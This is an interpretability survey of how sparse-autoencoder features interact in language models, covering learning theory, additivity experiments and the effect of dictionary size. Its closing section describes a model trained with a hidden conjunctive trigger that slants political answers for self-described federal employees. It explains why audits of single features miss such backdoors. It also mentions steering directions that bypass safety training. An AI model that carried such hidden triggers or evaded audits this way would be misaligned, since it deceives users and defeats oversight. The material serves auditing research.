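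If f stays between −1 and 1, the total weight is at most 1 by Parseval's identity, so at most 1/τ² groups can survive any step. After j steps, each group consists of the sets that share the same members T among the first j features. The algorithm can estimate a group's weight without listing its sets. It picks two random settings y and y′ of the first j features and one random setting z of the rest. The average of f(y, z) f(y′, z) χ_T(y) χ_T(y′) over many such picks estimates the group's total weight. This finds a parity of 20 features as easily as a parity of two, but it misses functions whose weight is spread over many small coefficients. An AND of 20 features, for example, has about a million coefficients, each about one millionth.

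Another expansion suits ANDs better because it represents an AND of 20 features as a single term. It writes any function of on/off inputs as a weighted sum of ANDs, and the coefficient of each AND is the finite difference over its features with all the others off. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (2026) shows how to find s terms of order at most d among n features with on the order of s·d·log(n/d) queries, which is close to the fewest possible. For 1,000 pair terms among 30 million features, this comes to about 48,000 queries, apart from a constant factor. The method requires exact answers, and extending it to noisy ones is an open question. It also assumes that only s terms exist, so it could not handle a model with a billion small pair effects.

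Queries also help with threshold functions, even when the fit is imperfect. *Efficient Proper Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces* (Neeman, 2026) gives a method that, for any two-valued f, finds a threshold function whose error is within ε of the best possible. The method runs in time poly(n) + 2^poly(1/ε), where poly is some polynomial. Earlier methods took n^poly(1/ε), even with queries.

These guarantees assume inputs that are on half the time. Queries help less in testable learning, where the learner must also verify from the data that the inputs follow the assumed distribution. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) proves that if learning sparse parities from noisy samples takes time n raised to a multiple of k, then so does learning approximate k-juntas in this setting, even with queries.

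Even a single AND is difficult to learn without any assumption about the distribution. Chen, Patel and Servedio (2026), in *A Mysterious Connection Between Tolerant Junta Testing and Agnostically Learning Conjunctions*, give the fastest known method for finding, from random examples, an AND that fits a behaviour nearly as well as the best AND does. It takes time 2^Õ(n^(1/3)), where n is the number of features and Õ hides powers of log n. For 30 million features, n^(1/3) is about 311.

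The inspector has fewer useful queries in a language model, which normally has about 235 features active at once. Switching on half of a 30-million-feature dictionary would put 15 million features into a vector of a few thousand numbers, and the output would reveal little about how the model treats text. If the inspector keeps to 235 features at a time, each query covers no more pairs than a token does, so any method would need at least 16 billion queries to confirm that no pair forms an AND.

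## How much single features and pairs explain in language models

Using the theory of Boolean functions, a researcher can remove subsets of the features active on a prompt and work out how much of the change in the output comes from single features, pairs and larger sets. Ma and colleagues did this on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Other researchers have looked for interactions inside a dictionary's decoder, among the words of a prompt and among steering directions.

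### The additivity residual

Let g(S) be the output when the model keeps the features in S, out of the 16 most active ones on a token, and loses the rest of the 16. For each order r, some function that only adds up effects of sets with at most r features comes closest to g. Ma and colleagues define the SAE additivity residual (SAE stands for sparse autoencoder) as

SAR_r = average squared error of that closest function / variance of g

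Both quantities weight all 65,536 subsets of the 16 features equally, so SAR_r is the share of the Fourier weight above order r. SAR₁ covers all interactions among two or more features, so it is 0 when the effects add exactly and small when those interactions together contribute little.

Running a model on all 65,536 subsets for each prompt would be slow, so Ma and colleagues ran 384 random subsets, fitted their functions on 256 and measured the error on the other 128. A function of single features has 17 coefficients and one that includes pairs has 137, so the measured residuals include some fitting error, mostly in the pair figures. When the number of fitting subsets rose from 224 to 256, the pair residual changed by about a fifth, although the predicted ranking of subsets barely changed.

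The models were Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with a dictionary for one layer about two thirds to three quarters of the way through. Each model did six tasks, which made 18 settings. The tasks were repeating a name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a pronoun, completing a fact, predicting which of two people a sentence should name, and making a greater-than comparison.

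### What happens when active features are removed

The median SAR₁ ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so single features explained 92 to 98 percent of the variance. Pairs usually recovered 60 to 90 percent of the remaining variance, though only 28 percent for the greater-than task in Gemma. When Ma and colleagues ranked the held-out subsets by predicted output, the average rank correlation with the true ranking was 0.978 using single features and 0.996 using pairs, and pairs improved it in all 18 settings. Replacing the 120 pair terms with 120 random triple terms gave worse rankings in every setting, so the improvement doesn't come just from having more coefficients.

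Despite high correlations, the single-feature function was wrong about whether removing a subset would raise or lower the output in 5 to 13 percent of cases, depending on the setting. With pairs included, the error rate was 2 to 11 percent.

The residual SAR₁ was smaller at the later layer in eight of nine comparisons, probably in part because fewer nonlinear steps remain after a late layer. It fell from 0.18 at layer 8 to 0.02 at layer 24 for repeating a name in Mistral, and from 0.28 at layer 8 to 0.09 at layer 27 for completing facts in Llama. The main results come from fairly late layers, so early features probably interact several times as much.

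To test whether the dictionary's choice of units matters, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures of them that span the same 16 dimensions and add up to the same total. The dictionary's features had a lower median SAR₁ than the mixtures in all 18 settings. The gap was large for verb agreement in Mistral (0.022 against 0.120) and negligible for the greater-than task in the same model (0.065 against 0.066).

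This is evidence that dictionaries find units whose effects add unusually well, but two details weaken it. Single mixtures also explained 82 to 98 percent of the variance, so much of the additivity comes from how the model responds to changes of this size, regardless of the units. Removing mixtures also creates activations that removing features can't, and later layers may respond less regularly to them. When half of the mixtures are kept, a feature's strength averages half its real value, with a standard deviation that is also half its real value, so about a third of the time it is negative or greater than its real value.

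The size of the removed contributions matters because a smooth function is nearly linear over small changes. Halving every removed contribution shrinks single effects to about a half and pair interactions to about a quarter, so the pairs' share of the variance falls to roughly a quarter of its previous value. Ma and colleagues found that halving the contributions lowered SAR₁ in eight of nine settings.

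The effects of removing features may not add up, even when a dictionary reconstructs activations accurately. Across six dictionaries for the same layer of Gemma 3 1B, predictions of the effects of removals had more errors on prompts with a high SAR₁. Reconstruction error was almost unrelated to these prediction errors.

### What 16 active features leave out

Sixteen features form 120 pairs. In the 30-million-feature dictionary, an average token activates 235 features, which form 27,495 pairs. SAR₁ also grew with group size in Gemma 3 1B, from 0.046 with 6 features to 0.087 with 20 on the greater-than task, and by less on two other tasks. The experiment stopped at 20 features, so the residual for all active features is unknown.

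An average over random subsets can also miss a rare combination. If the output changed only when all 16 features were present, 384 random subsets would have about a 0.6 percent chance of including the full set.

As explained earlier, results measured with each feature kept half the time do not carry over to ordinary text or to features that are inactive on the prompt. A small SAR₁ therefore supports short explanations of individual prompts, but it cannot show that few pairs in the whole dictionary interact.

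### Pair and triple terms inside a dictionary

Another approach is to build interactions into the dictionary. *PolySAE* keeps the ordinary encoder, so each feature still responds to one direction, and changes the decoder to

u = Uᵀf

x̂ = b + C₁u + λ₂C₂u² + λ₃C₃u³

The matrix U compresses the list of feature activations f into a shorter list u. The decoder squares and cubes each of the first 64 entries of u, and the matrices C₁, C₂ and C₃ map the results into activation space. Squaring creates the pair terms. If an entry of u is af₁ + bf₂, its square contains 2abf₁f₂, which is non-zero only when both features are active. Cubing creates triple terms in the same way.

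A dictionary of 16,384 features has 134 million pairs. Storing a separate output direction for each pair would take about 10¹¹ numbers in GPT-2 small, whose width is 768. This decoder adds about 3 percent to the size of an ordinary autoencoder because all the pairs share 64 output directions. It can represent regular interactions but not millions of irregular ones.

The experiments covered four models with up to about 2 billion parameters and three ways of enforcing sparsity, with 64 active features per token. The extra terms did not make reconstruction more accurate overall. Compared with an ordinary autoencoder, the error was higher in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and sparsity method, lower in 3 and the same in 2. If activations contained many products that sums of features miss, the extra terms should have reduced the error. However, 64 shared directions may be too few to capture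 these products, and an ordinary dictionary can also give a combination of features its own feature.

The benefit was that single features matched human categories better. For tasks such as identifying the language or sentiment of a text, the researchers chose the one feature that best separated two classes and scored it as a classifier using F1, which combines precision and recall. The score improved by about 8 percent on average. It rose by more than 10 points in GPT-2 small but only 1 to 5 points in Gemma 2 2B, the largest model.

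In GPT-2 small, the strength of a learned pair term was almost uncorrelated (0.06) with how often the two features were active together. The covariance of an ordinary dictionary's activations had a correlation of 0.82 with the same counts. A list of frequently co-active pairs would therefore be a poor guide to which pairs have strong terms. But many pairs could have strong terms by accident because the pairs share 64 directions, much as overlapping directions create interference weights. About 292,000 of 50 million candidate pairs had a noticeable term. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, judged how well 70,000 of these matched a concept combining the two features, and 12 percent received a high score.

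The researchers also tried steering GPT-2 small towards 27 combined concepts by adding the output directions of two features for each. With the new dictionary's directions for Canada and oil, the model completed a sentence about a disputed pipeline with "Keystone XL", while an ordinary dictionary's directions gave "Trans Mountain". The new dictionary did better on 21 of the 27 concepts. The test added no product term, so it shows that the dictionary's single features are useful but not that its pair terms are.

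### Interactions among the words of a prompt

Researchers have studied interactions among the parts of a prompt, such as words or sentences, for longer than interactions among features. They replace some parts with a placeholder and measure how the output changes. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" positive scores, although the two words express praise only in combination.

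A prompt of 1,000 words has about 8 trillion sets of five words, too many to test one by one. The SPEX method finds the large Fourier coefficients without listing the sets:

1. Choose masks (patterns of replaced words) that sort all coefficients into 256 groups, so that the outputs reveal the sum of each group. If few coefficients are large, most groups contain at most one.
2. Repeat with shifted masks, which reverse the sign of a coefficient depending on which words its set contains. The pattern of signs identifies the set, and an error-correcting code allows for some wrong signs.
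3. Subtract the coefficients found so far, which leaves some groups with a single large coefficient, and repeat.

This takes about 39,000 runs of the model for a prompt of 500 to 970 words. Kang and colleagues chose a code that can identify sets of up to about five words. They report that the sets usually have fewer than five words, but the method would have trouble finding much larger ones.

The table shows how much of the variance the method explained on new random masks, compared with the better of two methods that use only single parts. DistilBERT, a small language model, rated the film reviews. Llama 3.2 3B answered the questions. For Llama, the output was the log-perplexity of its original answer, which measures how unlikely that answer became.

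| Task | Parts in the prompt | Terms found, on average | Explained with interactions | Explained by single parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 370 | 100% | 84% |
| Film reviews | 128–255 words | 114 | 82% | 63% |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 71% | 59% |
| Questions needing arithmetic or counting | 32–63 words | 77 | 58% | 29% |
| Questions needing several sources | 8–15 sentences | 108 | 87% | 38% |
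| Questions needing several sources | 64–127 sentences | 73 | 63% | 53% |

Fewer than 400 terms explain a large share, but for long prompts they leave 29 to 37 percent or more unexplained. The rest could be many small terms, high-order terms, or both.

Pairs alone were often not enough. On questions that need several sources, with 8 to 15 sentences, a method that lists every set explained 63 percent of the variance with pairs, 77 percent with triples and 84 percent with sets of four. Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley was heading away from the five people, and the model answered wrongly 92 percent of the time. One of the strongest interactions pushing it toward the wrong answer had order four, combining both uses of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever".

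Kang and colleagues also compared the interactions they found with sentences that people had marked as necessary for an answer, and their method matched those sentences better than two earlier methods did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotations are a flat list, which makes them a doubtful check on how the parts combine.

Later studies agree that most interactions among words are negligible. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) finds that nearly all are close to zero on 20 sampled inputs across several models and datasets. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the top 3 to 5 percent of interactions nearly reproduce a model's output on every possible mask. The number of masks doubles with each added part, so this check works only for short lists of parts. There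 is also a theoretical argument for sparsity, but one of its conditions, listed in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026), is that very large sets contribute almost nothing, so the theory assumes low order instead of explaining it.

### Do higher-order interactions come with lower-order ones?

Finding important interactions would be much easier if they involved only features that also matter on their own. An inspector could test the 30 million features one at a time, keep perhaps 1,000 with clear effects, and examine the 499,500 pairs among them instead of all 4.5 × 10¹⁴ pairs.

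Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, find evidence for this hierarchy assumption among input parts. For each input, they listed the sets of parts with the largest coefficients, then checked whether each smaller set made by removing one member was also on the list. On 20 examples from each of two tasks, rating reviews and matching images to captions, it was there more than 80 percent of the time. Nearly every set could also be built up from the empty set one member at a time, with each intermediate set on the list.

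They used this regularity to reduce the number of runs about tenfold, by fitting decision trees to the model's outputs on random masks. A tree splits on one word at a time, so it finds a pair most easily when one of the words has an effect on its own. About 200 coefficients from the trees were enough to keep the trees' accuracy on the two tasks.

The trees did badly on an artificial function made of ten random five-way XORs, in which no set of fewer than five inputs has any effect. The assumption therefore fails for the functions that are, in theory, hardest to find.

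Applying the assumption to dictionary features would also be risky. When each input is on half the time, an AND always has lower-order terms, so the high rates that Butler and colleagues found may show only that the models combine words more like ANDs and ORs than like XORs. When features are rare, an AND's lower-order terms almost vanish, so a search that starts from single effects on ordinary text would miss the AND.

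### Why steering looks less additive than removal

Ma and colleagues also applied their residual to 16 published steering directions for Llama 3.1 8B, each with a fixed strength and a different layer between 12 and 30. They tried 1,024 combinations and measured accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with up to ten options. Single directions left 64 percent of the variance unexplained. Adding pairs reduced this to 39 percent and raised the rank correlation from 0.587 to 0.779.

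The table puts this beside other results on roughly comparable terms, as the share of variance unexplained on held-out combinations.

| What the researchers changed | Output | Left by single effects | Left after adding pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 active features, Llama 3.1 8B, layer 21 (greater-than task) | Logit difference | 6% | 2% |
| The same at layer 8 | Logit difference | 32% | 10% |
| 16 steering directions, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy | 64% | 39% |
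| 32–63 words of a film review | Logit | 32% | 10% |
| 8–15 sentences, questions needing several sources | Log-perplexity | 62% | 37% |

Steering may look less additive partly because of how answers are scored. An answer counts as correct only if the right option has the highest logit. This cutoff acts like a feature's threshold, so two directions whose effects add perfectly in logits can together change an answer that neither changes alone. Averaging over 1,400 questions smooths out some of this.

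The design of the intervention matters too. Ma and colleagues removed features at a single layer, so the contributions added up exactly until the next nonlinear step. The steering directions were added at 16 layers, so a direction added at layer 12 changed what the later layers computed before the next direction was added. The steering directions also had the same strength on every question, whether or not the text involved the features. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. Steering at one layer with a logit as the output would show how much of the difference comes from the measurement method.

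The pair model was also hard to fit. In 5 of the 14 subjects, it predicted new combinations worse than single directions alone did. For law, the unexplained share rose from 77 to 93 percent. Adding pairs cannot make the best possible fit worse, so the worse predictions come from estimating 137 coefficients from 512 combinations.

Other studies report mixed results when steering directions are combined. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) cites earlier findings that several directions added at one layer can interfere destructively and that using separate layers works better. Ma and colleagues used separate layers and still found large interactions. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026), directions for language, conciseness and bypassing safety training combine reliably when each is added at the right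 layer and strength, and more effectively when they are nearly at right angles.

Some of the reported interference may not be interaction in the sense used here, because the effects can still add exactly. *ORBIT* (2026) measures a cosine of −0.45 between the directions for a concise style and an expert style, so adding both partly cancels each. Each direction on its own also reduces the other trait, so an inspector could predict the cancellation by testing each direction separately and measuring both traits.

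The effects of removing components don't always add up either. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing a whole group of attention heads damaged a model's ability to continue repeated sequences far more than the sum of the damage from removing its parts separately. This is a sign of redundancy, in which some heads can take over when others are missing. Butler and colleagues studied 96 heads at a time, from three neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and measured accuracy on history questions. They found that interactions, especially within a layer, accounted for more of the variance in later layers, the opposite of the usual trend for dictionary features. Some of the within-layer interactions may come from their procedure. After removing heads, they scaled up the output of the remaining heads in the layer to compensate, so each head's contribution depended on how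 many others they had removed.

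## How dictionary size changes the interactions

The counts so far were for a dictionary of fixed size. But researchers choose that size, and they can train a dictionary of a thousand features or a million on the same activations. A larger dictionary adds concepts that the smaller one missed. It also splits some concepts into parts and merges others into combinations. Both splitting and merging change the number of interactions an inspector would find, even though the model is the same.

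### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace one general feature. Bricken and colleagues, for example, found that a feature for base64 text split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

Suppose features A and B interact, and a larger dictionary splits each into m parts. Any part of A may now occur with any part of B, so one interaction becomes up to m², and a three-way interaction becomes up to m³. With m = 10, that is 100 pairs or 1,000 triples, though the model's parameters still need to encode the interaction only once. If the other features split the same way, the total number of pairs in the dictionary also grows by a factor of about m², so the share of pairs that interact can stay the same while the list of interactions becomes 100 times as long.

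Splitting also makes each interaction harder to detect. If all combinations of parts are equally common, each of the 100 pairs is active together on only a hundredth of the tokens where A and B were active together. An inspector needs 100 times as much text to see each pair equally often. Each pair's average effect per token also falls by a factor of 100, so pruning may remove it. At the cutoff that Turner, Wu and Batson used, 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per token, a connection with a score of 10⁻⁹ would be kept, but 100 connections with scores of 10⁻¹¹ would all be pruned.

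Absorption is a related problem, in which a general feature stays inactive on some inputs it should cover because a narrower feature is active there. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature for words that start with L, which is inactive on "lion" because a feature for lions is active. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is higher for two active features than for one. Training can therefore add the "starts with L" direction to the lion feature's output direction and leave the general feature off.

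As in the earlier toy model with "Paris", absorption hides pairs of concepts that occur together. It also adds connections. Any later feature that depends on a word starting with L also needs an input from the lion feature. If 200 words that start with L have features that absorb the letter, one connection becomes 201.

### When a pair becomes a single feature

A larger dictionary can also give a combination, such as a coloured shape, its own feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents objects of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one per colour and one per shape, so each object activates two. A larger one might have nine, one per coloured shape, so each object activates only one. If both reconstruct the activations equally well, the sparsity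 penalty favours the larger dictionary.

Suppose the model raises a logit by 1 when the input is a blue square and otherwise leaves it unchanged. In the six-feature dictionary, neither "blue" nor "square" has an effect alone, so the pair has an interaction of +1. In the nine-feature dictionary, the feature for blue squares raises the logit by 1 without any interaction. Now suppose the model raises the logit for any blue object. Describing this takes one feature in the six-feature dictionary and three in the nine-feature dictionary.

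With more attributes, intermediate dictionaries are possible. Suppose every object has six attributes, such as colour, shape and size, each with ten possible values. A dictionary can represent the attributes separately or in groups of two, three or six. The last column of the table shows what happens to a single interaction between values of two attributes in different groups.

| Attributes per feature | Features | Active per object | Pairs that can be active together | The interaction becomes |
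|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 6 | 1,500 | 1 pair |
| 2 | 300 | 3 | 30,000 | 100 pairs |
| 3 | 2,000 | 2 | 1 million | 10,000 pairs |
| 6 | 1 million | 1 | 0 | 10,000 single features |

As the dictionary grows, each object has fewer active pairs, but the list of pairs that can occur gets longer, until it suddenly disappears in the last row. That dictionary has no interactions because it is a lookup table with an entry for every possible object. (In the last row all six attributes share a group, so the interaction appears as an effect of every entry that contains both values.)

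Representing k attributes with v values each takes k × v entries if every value has its own feature, and vᵏ entries if every full combination does. A language model represents many attributes, so the second number is far larger. A dictionary with an entry for every pair of 30 million features would need 4.5 × 10¹⁴ entries and would still leave the three-way interactions. A dictionary with an entry for every complete set of active features would need a new entry for nearly every token of text. An inspector would have no combinations left to check, but reading the entries would be about as much work as reading the training data.

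The number of interactions therefore depends on both the model and the dictionary. A low count can mean that the model combines its concepts in simple ways, or that the dictionary has single entries for whole combinations of concepts. Comparing two dictionaries requires counting their entries as well as the interactions between them.

### What happens as real dictionaries grow

Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304 features. The average number of active features per token rose only from 35.2 to 43.9, so the number of active pairs per token rose from about 600 to about 940. The total number of pairs in the dictionary grew about 16,000-fold, so the average pair was active together about 10,000 times less often in the widest dictionary than in the narrowest. This would happen whatever the features meant, as long as the number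 active per token hardly changed.

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom measured how features occur together in GPT-2 small dictionaries of up to 49,152 features and in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. In both models, the rate at which pairs were active together fell steadily as the dictionaries widened, which mostly follows from the arithmetic above. But pairs that occurred together more often than they would if features were independent also became less common.

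To find groups of related features, they linked features by Jaccard overlap and removed the weakest links until no group had more than 200 members. As the dictionaries widened, the groups became smaller and the share of features belonging to one fell, then levelled off. The method chooses a separate cutoff for each dictionary, so group sizes at different widths are not strictly comparable. Clarke attributes the decline mainly to feature splitting. If so, it doesn't show that the model combines fewer concepts, because the number of active pairs per object also falls in the table above, where the objects stay the same.

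Some of the surviving groups are hard to understand one feature at a time. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, one group has a feature for each day of the week and an eighth that looks like a second feature for Tuesday. When this eighth feature is active together with a day feature, it marks a day name with no space in front of it. Someone who read only its top examples would mislabel it.

Another group of features, in Gemma 2 2B, responds to the word "of" in phrases about quantity. One feature is active on all of these phrases, and two others respond mainly to "some of" and "all of", respectively. The relative strengths of those two distinguish phrases in between, such as "many of" and "almost all of". That dictionary has about 80 active features per token. In a dictionary of the same width with only 22 active features per token, Clarke and colleagues found a similar group with much more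 distinct categories, which suggests that the features in that group combine less.

### No standard set of features

If dictionaries approached a final list of concepts as they grew, the number of interactions would level off too. Leask and colleagues tested whether dictionaries do this by moving features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a technique they call stitching. A feature that reduces the reconstruction error when added carries information the smaller dictionary was missing, while one that increases the error duplicates information it already had. Testing every combination would take too long, so for GPT-2 they treated a feature as new if its output direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary.

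By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary were new compared with the smallest. One of them responds to "make sure", and the closest features in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding the new features to the smaller dictionary raised the number of features active per token. Replacing the smaller dictionary's features with their counterparts among the larger one's remaining features lowered that number on average, because the larger dictionary represented the same information with fewer active features. Some of these counterparts resembled several features in the smaller dictionary at once, which suggests that they were combinations.

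To take such combinations apart, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, a meta-autoencoder, on the output directions of the first. It described 49,152 directions using 2,304 meta-features, with about four active for each direction. The feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into meta-features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of meta-features, GPT-4o mini picked the correct feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected by chance.

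For the same layer, the large dictionary has about 42 active features per token, which form about 880 of its 1.2 billion possible pairs. If each of those features were replaced by its four meta-features from the small dictionary, up to 170 would be active per token, forming about 14,000 of only 2.7 million possible pairs. An inspector using the small dictionary would therefore have far fewer pairs to check, and each would occur more often on average.

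The meta-features explain only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so neither list is complete. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and they recommend choosing a size to suit the task. They studied two fairly small models and no very large dictionaries.

### Adding an adjective to a noun

Counting pairs across different texts is simplest if features behave like items in a bag, where adding a concept to a text adds features without removing any. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so its features should then include those of "shovel". *Beyond a Bag of Features* tests this with 200 nouns. The researchers put each noun into the sentence "This is a …", added up to five suitable adjectives one at a time, and recorded which features were active on the noun.

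Adding adjectives switched off between 20 and 60 percent of the noun's features in most cases. The loss grew with the number of adjectives and was often larger in deeper layers. A pair stays active only if both of its features do, so losing 20 percent of the features removes about 36 percent of the pairs, and losing 60 percent removes about 84 percent. The active pairs on "shovel" would therefore be a fairly poor guide to those on "yellow shovel".

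When the researchers applied the same encoder to earlier layers, they found that about 60 percent of the features lost in the middle layers had been active earlier. About 80 percent of these had an input close to zero on the noun at the layer where they disappeared, so they had faded. Only a few had strongly negative inputs, which would suggest active suppression.

The cause of these losses is still unclear. A sufficiently wide autoencoder kept the features of both concepts when they occurred together in artificial activations built from known concepts. Overlap between directions seems too weak to explain the losses in real models. Absorption probably doesn't fully explain them either, since dictionaries designed to reduce it lost features at similar rates. TopK dictionaries cause some losses by design, because they allow exactly k active features and must drop an old one whenever a new one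 becomes active.

Adding the word "yellow" to a prompt differs from adding a "yellow" feature to an activation, because the word also removes other features. An interaction measured as a finite difference between features therefore poorly predicts what happens when the corresponding words appear together.

### Training for simpler features

If splitting and merged combinations distort the count, one remedy is to train dictionaries whose features are harder to break down. Levinson trains the main dictionary and a meta-autoencoder at the same time. The main dictionary pays a penalty for every feature whose output direction the meta-autoencoder can easily rebuild:

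penalty for feature i = exp(−errorᵢ / σ²)

Here errorᵢ is the squared reconstruction error for feature i's direction, and σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. The penalty is close to 1 for features that are simple mixtures of common directions and close to 0 for unusual ones.

In GPT-2 large, the best penalty setting reduced the average absolute phi coefficient between features by 7.5 percent, far more than the variation between separately trained ordinary dictionaries, but raised reconstruction error by 9.3 percent. An ordinary feature for the word "too" split into one for "too hot" and one for "me too", and a feature for "let" split into three. A penalty about three times as strong made features occur together more often, and results on Gemma 2 9B were inconclusive.

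This method makes features less correlated and changes which pairs are active on each token, but it can't reduce the number of active pairs. Both the new dictionary and the ordinary one had an average of 64 active features per token, which form about 2,000 pairs.

Matryoshka autoencoders are designed to keep general features general. Training requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on its own, then a larger part that includes the first, and so on. The early features have to cover broad concepts, so specific features are less able to absorb them. Where this works, more pairs of features are active together, since "starts with L" and "lion" are now both active on "lion". These pairs are real, and they replace the many extra connections that absorption creates.

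The evidence for Matryoshka dictionaries is mixed. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) tested absorption in GPT-2 small on ten families of concepts, such as months and animals. Absorption averaged 46 percent in the Matryoshka dictionary, compared with 53 and 55 percent in two ordinary designs. But the Matryoshka dictionary did no better than the best ordinary design at keeping features for first letters fully active, and Matryoshka dictionaries showed about the same losses as others in the adjective test.

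The Kronecker design of Kurochkin and colleagues builds combinations into the encoder, whereas PolySAE adds them to the decoder. It divides the dictionary into h groups, called heads. Each head has m components of one type and n of another, and a feature for every pairing of the two types. If u and v are the inputs to the two components, the feature's activation is

√(u × v) if u and v are both positive, and 0 otherwise

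so each feature is an AND of two components. A version with 1,024 heads and m = n = 4 gets 16,384 features from 8,192 components. TopK then keeps the strongest ones.

This turns some pairs of components into single features, as in the colour and shape example, but it also creates new co-active pairs. If three components of each type are on in one head, all nine of their combinations can be active, forming 36 pairs. Features in the same head were more correlated than features in different heads, and training increased the difference. Pairs within a head are predictable and easy to list, since with 16 features per head there are only 122,880 of them, less than 0.1% of the dictionary's pairs. But some correlated features end up in different heads, so the remaining pairs can't be ignored.

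Compared with a TopK dictionary, the Kronecker version tended to have less absorption and a similar rate of splitting. Studying its 8,192 components instead of its features would shorten the list, but the components were harder to interpret, and some responded to several unrelated things.

### Concepts that need several dimensions

Some splitting happens because a concept spans more than one dimension. In Mistral 7B, the activations for the twelve months lie on a ring in calendar order, and moving an activation around the ring changes which month the model predicts. An ordinary feature has only one dimension, so it takes several to cover the ring.

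Dalili and Mahdavi work out how many directions such a concept requires. Suppose that it fills a region of a d-dimensional space at distance t from the origin, and that at most k of its features may be active at once. To reconstruct every point to within ε, the dictionary needs at least on the order of

(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

directions when k is less than d. When k equals d, d directions are enough. For a full circle with one active feature, an error of 10 percent of the radius requires 32 directions, and an error of 1 percent requires 315. With two active features, two directions suffice if activations can be negative.

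An ordinary dictionary may split the circle into more than two features even when two would be enough. Using the two axes to describe a point halfway between them, at distance 1 from the center, takes two activations of 0.71, a total of 1.41. A feature that points straight at it needs only one activation of 1. A training penalty on the total activation therefore favors extra directions. Dalili and Mahdavi prove this only for that penalty and say that their proof does not establish the same result for TopK.

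They did see a similar effect in TopK dictionaries trained on artificial activations. When they cut the number of active features from 64 to 32, the number of directions used for a 16-dimensional concept rose from about 32 to 647, but the number for a four-dimensional concept stayed near 8. Making a dictionary sparser can thus reduce the number of active pairs on each token while greatly increasing the number across the whole dictionary.

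Their alternative is a subspace autoencoder, in which each unit is a group of several directions and the sparsity rule applies to groups. A group can be active at any point in its subspace and still counts as one unit. In Mistral 7B, they selected 77 ordinary features that respond to the names of months but only 8 such groups, and a single group preserved the whole ring that the months form. If two such concepts interacted, there could be up to 77² = 5,929 pairs of features to check in the ordinary dictionary, but only 8² = 64 pairs of groups in the subspace version.

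The groups also showed less absorption in the GPT-2 comparison, averaging 24 percent for concept families, about half the Matryoshka dictionary's average. A classifier that used one group to identify which member of a family was present, such as which weekday, was right 86 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the best ordinary design. However, reconstruction was slightly worse, and short descriptions were less accurate at predicting when a unit was active.

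*Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) reports similar results for images. One group represents the parts of an arch continuously from bottom to top, and another represents the orientation of curves, which single features had split into pieces. Each group had 16 dimensions but rarely used more than about four. If concepts in language models are similar, much of the splitting in current dictionaries may come from forcing concepts with a few dimensions into single directions.

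The table compares the number of pairs in these designs at the sizes the researchers tested. A unit is a feature, except in the subspace design, where it is a whole group.

| Design | Units | Active per token | Active pairs per token | Pairs in the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint meta-autoencoder (Levinson) | 20,480 | 64 | 2,016 | 210 million |
| Kronecker (Kurochkin and colleagues) | 16,384 | up to 64 | up to 2,016 | 134 million |
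| Matryoshka, as tested by Dalili and Mahdavi | 24,576 | 120 | 7,140 | 302 million |
| Subspace (Dalili and Mahdavi) | 4,096 groups of 6 | 20 | 190 | 8.4 million |

Only the subspace design reduces the count substantially, by a factor of 36 compared with the Matryoshka dictionary with the same number of directions. This is because each group has six coordinates, so a pair of groups contains 36 pairs of coordinates. But an inspector saves work only if one rule describes how two whole groups combine, such as "move three months around the ring". One group in the GPT-2 dictionary responds to days, months, years and seasons in different regions of its subspace, so its interactions with other groups may need a separate rule for each region.

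## Harmful combinations of harmless features

A harmful behaviour may depend on several features at once, whichever dictionary an inspector chooses. A condition that sets off a behaviour only when several features are active together is called a conjunctive trigger. For example, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to slant its political views only when a user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. When only one condition holds, the model answers normally.

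### Why an audit of single features can miss it

The argument has three premises:

1. Every feature passes inspection. The inspector reads texts on which the feature is active, and perhaps removes or amplifies it alone. A feature for federal employees looks harmless, and so does one for policy questions.
2. The behaviour needs k features together, so no single feature produces it.
3. Nothing in the audit brings those k features together.

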